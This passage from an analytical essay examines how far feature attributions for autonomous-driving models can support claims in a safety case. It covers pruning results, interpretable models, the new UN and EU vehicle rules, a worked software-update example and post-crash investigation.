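The paper's introduction lists greater sparsity among the benefits of pruning, but these figures show no increase, and pruning before training made the LISA attributions more diffuse. Suwal and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that sparsity hardly changed, but argue that the heat maps still look clearer, which is a judgement of plausibility.

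They measured faithfulness with ROAD, the removal test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. On LISA, the accuracy of most pruned networks fell faster as the highest-scoring pixels were removed, which the researchers take as evidence of more faithful attributions. On GTSRB, the curves for pruned and unpruned networks overlapped. The paper reports these results only as curves, without summary numbers.

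The LISA result may also arise because pruned networks are more fragile, so that their accuracy falls faster whichever pixels are removed. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would show how much of the difference comes from fragility. Without this test, the study is weak evidence that pruning makes attributions more faithful. Pruning also reduced accuracy on LISA by 2 to 6 percentage points.

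### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who cite her, describe interpretable models as those that can be explained without a stand-in model or gradient calculation. Examples include additive models and short lists of rules. The argument is strong where such a model performs well enough, because an engineer can read the rule that made the car brake rather than rely on a separate attribution that might misdescribe it.

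Additive models also remove some of the disagreement between methods. Laberge and colleagues show that, for an additive model, SHAP and a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines give identical scores if both use the whole dataset as the baseline. Different additive models can still give conflicting explanations, as the house-price models did for the missing garage.

Additive models cannot represent one feature changing the effect of another. In the earlier example of a car that may be crawling, a blocked lane raises the braking level from 0 to 4 at normal speed but has no effect at walking pace. An additive model would have to give the blocked lane the same effect at both speeds. The developer can add a term for the combination of speed and lane, but every such term makes the model harder to read.

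Replacing a neural network with boosted trees may bring back the attribution problem that the change was supposed to solve. Boosted trees handle combinations of features automatically, and people often describe trees as interpretable, but the models in DASH had about 75 trees on average. If each tree applied six tests in a row, a model of that size could contain up to 4,800 rules. Caraker and colleagues still use SHAP to explain their models.

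Suwal and colleagues note that interpretable models that perform well on images and video are difficult to build. A more realistic design would combine a black-box perception network with a readable planner. An engineer could then see that the car braked because the network detected a pedestrian 8 metres ahead, but would need another method to find out why the network detected one.

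## What attributions can support in a safety case

A developer who cites attributions in a safety case has to use them to support specific claims, such as "this version slows at crossings because of the pedestrians there". Each kind of disagreement weakens only some of these claims. Regulations determine whether the developer has to explain the model's decisions at all, and they are changing quickly.

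### What regulators ask for

In June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and show that their test environments are credible and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor the vehicles after deployment and install equipment that records safety-relevant data. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

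The rules exist in two versions because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the member countries on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is the parallel text under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, each signatory should start a national process to adopt all or part of it, but can give notice that it is unable to.

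Both texts leave the developer some freedom in choosing evidence. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A developer could therefore include attributions as evidence in the safety case, and an assessor would have to decide how strongly they support it.

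Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions from Regulation No. 185 that concern tests. Assessors must check whether the developer's tests suit the safety case in terms of "coverage, consistency, and relevance". The developer must also set metrics and targets for how well the tests cover the operational design domain (the conditions the system is meant to drive in). None of the quoted provisions requires explaining an individual decision. But Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and chose these provisions for that reason, so they don't show what the rest of the regulation contains.

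In October 2026, during discussions about amending the regulation, Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that it is hard to see how the model decides, reproduce its results, and find root causes after accidents. A later update, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports that governments and industry both consider the existing regulation generally applicable to end-to-end systems. They recognise that explainability is important but do not want to treat these systems as a special case. Japan proposes to explore explainability further, which may lead to an amendment or only to new guidance. A specific duty to explain end-to-end models is therefore still a proposal.

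Any duty to provide explanations would need a way to assess compliance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no corresponding assessment provision. If regulators required explanations without specifying how to test their faithfulness, developers could comply by submitting heat maps that merely look plausible.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems, who must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. However, Article 2(2), as adopted in 2024, excludes AI in products covered by the vehicle type-approval regulation from most of the Act, including Article 13. The Act still affects cars indirectly, because the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles.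 The existing EU rules for fully automated vehicles focus on traffic scenarios, the manufacturer's safety concept and validation results.

Other documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 potential chapters, including ones on safety cases and data monitoring, but none is specifically about explaining a model's decisions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component breaking, such as when a perception network fails to detect a pedestrian. Kuznietsov and colleagues report that the standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard but does not define them for AI. They also describe ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, as a draft with unclear scope. ISO published it later in 2024.

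An attribution would make a poor acceptance criterion because its values depend on the method and baseline. A planner could also meet a requirement that pedestrians receive at least half of the total attribution at crossings and still stop too late.

### Which disagreement weakens which claim

Suppose that the safety case cites an attribution as evidence that a model relies on some feature X. The statement could mean any of the following:

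| Claim | Evidence it needs | Disagreement that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| "This version relied on X in this scene" | Faithfulness, tested on this version | Between repeated runs of one method, or between methods meant to measure the same quantity |
| "This version relies on X in scenes like this" | Faithfulness across a sample of such scenes | Between similar scenes |
| "Models trained this way rely on X" | Stability under retraining | Between retrained models |
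| "The updated version still relies on X" | A direct comparison of the two versions | Between the old version and the new one |
| "X is the right thing to rely on" | Evidence about traffic | Between the attribution and human labels, but only weakly |

For the claim about a single scene, the developer has to specify what "relied on" means. When the car brakes only for a pedestrian who is both close and approaching, closeness can correctly score 1 by removal and 0.5 by SHAP. A better claim would be that deleting the pedestrian raises the planned speed at the crossing from 0 to 8 metres per second. An assessor can check this by rerunning the model, whether or not SHAP and LIME agree.

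The attribution may change sharply between two similar scenes. If deleting the pedestrian has the same effect in both, the change probably comes from the attribution method, and the deletion results can support the claim about similar scenes. If the effect also changes sharply, the model treats the scenes differently, and the developer has to narrow the claim.

A claim about every model that a training procedure produces needs a sample of models. Suppose that a share $p$ of them would not rely on X. The probability that $n$ independently trained models all rely on it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ at 95% confidence:

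$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 20 retrained models all rely on a given feature, up to 14% of future ones may not. With 100 models, that limit falls to 3%. The limit applies only while the training data and settings stay the same, so it doesn't cover an update that adds data from a new city.

Agreement between models or attribution methods cannot establish that a feature is the right one to rely on. A hundred retrained models could all react to the van at the crossing and ignore the pedestrian in front of it, and every attribution method could correctly identify the van as the feature they relied on. To show that a car should react to the pedestrian, the developer needs evidence such as traffic law, stopping distances and crash records. Human labels can help, but they mostly record what people think a driver would notice.

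### Claims about a frozen model

A car runs one version of the software at a time. Whether a pedestrian affected the path that version planned in a given scene depends only on that version and that scene. Disagreement between retrained models therefore cannot refute a claim about the version in the car, even if 50 of them would have planned the same path for other reasons.

Everything that affects the model's output has to be frozen, including the network's weights, the image processing before it, the decision thresholds and any random numbers used at run time. If the same input can produce different paths, the claim has to be about how often the pedestrian changes the path.

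Disagreement between the attributions of retrained models can be a reason to suspect the attribution method, but the models may also really differ. In the experiments on house prices and wines in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, models with different top features often did not respond to changes in those features as their attributions predicted. Testing the deployed version is more direct. An engineer can repeat the attribution calculation on that version to measure sampling error, then delete the features it ranks highest and lowest to see whether the output changes as expected.

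A more serious limitation is that the claim covers so little. One scene in which the car reacted to a pedestrian is weak evidence for a claim about a whole city. The developer can strengthen the evidence by sampling more scenes. If deleting the pedestrian changes the plan in all of 300 randomly selected crossing scenes, the formula above gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such scenes are exceptions. The evidence then comes from the deletions, and the attribution only helps the developer choose what to delete. This is useful when a scene contains 60 objects and the planner is slow.

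Claims that a model does not use a feature are harder to support. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that explanations could help show compliance with data protection law by providing evidence that a driving system works without personally identifying features. Low scores for faces and number plates would be weak evidence of this, because features with scores near zero can still noticeably affect a prediction. Comparing the planned paths before and after blurring every face and number plate would be more convincing, although it could still miss a rare scene in which a face matters.

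Claims about a frozen model also apply only to that version, so a developer who releases new software every month has to repeat the tests every month or argue that the results carry over.

### A software update

Suppose that a model estimates the probability that a pedestrian will step into the road within two seconds, and the car slows if the estimate is at least 0.5. The model has two yes/no inputs: whether the pedestrian is at the kerb and whether the car ahead is braking. The developer retrains it and compares both versions on 10,000 held-out scenes from busy city streets:

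| Pedestrian at kerb | Car ahead braking | Scenes | Old version's estimate | New version's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,960 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| No | No | 8,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two versions make the same decision in all but 40 scenes. If the pedestrian stepped out in 10 of the 20 scenes in each row, both versions have the same accuracy and miss the same number of pedestrians.

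The attributions, however, have changed. In the old version, the kerb scores 0.6 and the braking car 0.2, measured against a scene with neither condition. In the new version, these scores are reversed. Both versions add the two contributions, so SHAP and removal scores agree, and the choice between these methods cannot explain the change.

An assessor should first check that the developer used the same scenes, method and baseline for both versions. A new baseline can change the ranking even if the model is identical. Suppose the baseline is the average training scene, and that in the old recordings pedestrians are at the kerb 20% of the time and cars ahead are braking 20% of the time. The old version's scores are then $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ for the kerb and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ for the braking car. If the new recordings mostly show crossings, with pedestrians at the kerb in 90% of them,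 the kerb's score for the same old version drops to $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, and the braking car, still at 0.16, comes first.

Once she has ruled this out, the assessor can conclude that the new version's estimate depends more on the car ahead. If the safety case states that the predictor relies mainly on the pedestrian's position, the developer has to withdraw or revise it. She can't conclude that the old attributions were wrong, because they described a different model. She also can't tell yet whether the new version is more dangerous. Using the car ahead can be sensible, since the driver of that car may have seen a pedestrian whom the sensors missed.

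The next test should separate the two features that nearly always occur together. The developer can delete the car ahead from the 1,960 scenes in which both conditions hold and run both versions again. The old version's estimate falls to 0.7, so the car still slows. The new version's estimate falls to 0.3, and the car drives on towards a pedestrian at the kerb. The altered scenes are realistic because a street without a car ahead is ordinary.

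How much this matters depends on where the car will drive. Suppose the company expands to quiet suburbs, where 500 of every 10,000 scenes have a pedestrian at the kerb and no braking car ahead, and the pedestrian steps out in half of them. The old version would slow for all 250 pedestrians who step out, and the new version would slow for none. The assessor should therefore refuse the update for the suburbs and require further tests before accepting it for the city, where the same situation also occurs.

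The attribution exposed a gap in the test set, which contained only 20 scenes with a pedestrian at the kerb and no braking car ahead. The developer can add such scenes to the training and test data, retrain the model and repeat the comparison. If the next version slows whether or not there is a car ahead, the assessor can accept a changed ranking. She would still want tests in which the model drives, in simulation and on a track, because deleting a car from a recording doesn't show how the situation would develop.

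Some changes in ranking matter less. If the top feature had changed from a pedestrian's distance in one video frame to the distance in the next, the relevant test would have a pedestrian step out between the two frames. An unchanged ranking would not justify skipping the behavioural tests, since two models can have the same scores and respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input.

Past retraining experiments can help engineers judge how seriously to take a reversal in the ranking of two features. Suppose that 5% of updates contain a data-processing fault, and that such a fault reverses the ranking half the time. If ordinary retraining reverses it in only 2% of cases, a reversal raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 57%. If ordinary retraining reverses it in 48% of cases, the probability stays at about 5%. A reversal is therefore a useful warning only for pairs whose ranking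 is normally stable.

Regulators have not settled how closely to supervise such updates. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system". According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would regulate AI through the developer's own processes, including verification and change control, and model updates would not need new approval. In the example above, an approval authority under this scheme might not examine the new version before release. Safety would then depend on whether the developer's change-control procedure included a test with the car ahead deleted, since a check of accuracy alone would have let the update through.

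### After a crash

Japan wants to explore explainability mainly as a basis for root cause analysis and corrective action, but both require more than an attribution can provide. If the new predictor fails to slow the car and it hits a pedestrian, an attribution may show that the estimate was low because no car ahead was braking. The root cause is the training data, in which pedestrians and braking cars ahead nearly always occurred together, and a release test that did not separate the two.

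An investigator could start from the attribution. She would rerun the logged scene with a braking car added, and if the predictor now forecast that the pedestrian would step out, that would confirm the forecast's dependence on the braking car. She would then count how often the two conditions occurred separately in the training data. She would ask the developer to retrain with more such scenes and check that the new version slows in the logged scene and in similar ones. The attribution speeds up the first step but does not replace the others.

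The first step in using attributions to investigate a crash is to recompute them. For a camera-based planner, this requires the recorded images and a copy of the software as it was at the time of the crash. The UN rules require storage of safety-relevant data, but a log of speeds, braking commands and system states would not be enough.

Much of the monitoring of deployed vehicles needs no access to the model. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation on indicators that warn of risky driving, which researchers tested on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision did so with 0.832. These scores may be high partly because a car about to hit another is necessarily close to it. Even so, a regulator can compute these indicators in the same way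 for every manufacturer, whereas attributions depend on the model and the method. The regulator could not tell from the indicators, however, why a car followed too closely.

### How much an explanation should count

Kuznietsov and colleagues call explanation "fundamental" to meeting the requirements for AI in autonomous driving. They found no published requirements specific to AI in this field, so they took general ones from the European Commission's ethics guidelines and a risk management framework by the American standards institute NIST. They argue that explanations help meet several of these, including transparency, accountability and the ability to debug a model, but stress that explanation alone does not make AI trustworthy.

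This is a good argument for wanting insight into driving models, but it gives limited support to attributions in particular. Both of its starting points are guidance, which developers are not legally required to follow. The review also uses "explanation" broadly, to include models that are interpretable by design and may not need attributions.

The opposite view is that a safety case should rest on behaviour. In its comments on the draft global regulation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of autonomous vehicles, asks for objective, scenario-based performance metrics and acceptance criteria, and objects to rules about manufacturers' internal processes. The main part of the comments does not discuss attributions, but the Alliance's criteria would exclude most of them. Its members would benefit from fewer rules about internal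 processes, but objective and repeatable criteria are a reasonable demand. An attribution can meet that demand only if everyone agrees in advance on the method, the baseline and the treatment of absent features.

Behavioural testing also has limits, which the Alliance touches on when it complains that the draft has no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. By the formula above, showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one in a million scenes requires about 3 million independent tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to scenes like those in the tests. The best reason to want explanations in a safety case is that they could support predictions about other scenes. For example, an engineer who knew that a planner stops for any solid object in its path could expect it to stop for a fallen wardrobe, even if nobody had tested one.

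Attributions seldom show what general rule a planner follows. A white mattress in one scene could get a high score whether the planner stops for all solid objects or only for white ones. To find out which, the engineer has to change the mattress's colour and run the planner again, which is another behavioural test. Attributions therefore can't replace behavioural tests, though they can help engineers choose which ones to run.

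Atakishiyev and colleagues, who argue that explanations can improve safety, cite four problems that Salay and colleagues identified with machine learning in cars. Different training runs can give different results on the same data, the training data may omit critical situations, measured error rates may be unreliable, and the models are hard to interpret. Attributions most directly address the difficulty of interpreting models, but the software update shows that they can also help with situations missing from the training data. They cannot stabilise training or make an unreliable error rate reliable.

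Spieker and colleagues suggest that engineers ask what reasons a good model could have for a prediction. In a safety case, this question belongs in the hazard analysis, before anyone examines the deployed model. The developer trains a varied set of good models and lists what they rely on, such as the pedestrian's position, the car ahead or a van at the crossing. For each item, the developer writes a test in which relying on it would lead to a mistake, then runs the deployed model on all the tests. Disagreement between retrained models is useful because each additional reason suggests another test. The list may still be incomplete, since all the models can share a shortcut that nobody notices.

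They also suggest training models to produce plausible explanations, for example by penalising a model when its attributions differ from human relevance labels. They warn that this makes the model more dependent on the quality of the labels. It would also make the attributions weaker evidence. Normally, an attribution that highlights the pedestrian is at least a weak sign that the model uses the pedestrian. But a model trained to produce such attributions may have learned to do so without braking for pedestrians any more reliably. An assessor would then have to disregard the match with the labels and rely on tests that the developer did not use in training, such as deleting the pedestrian from the input and checking whether the car still stops.
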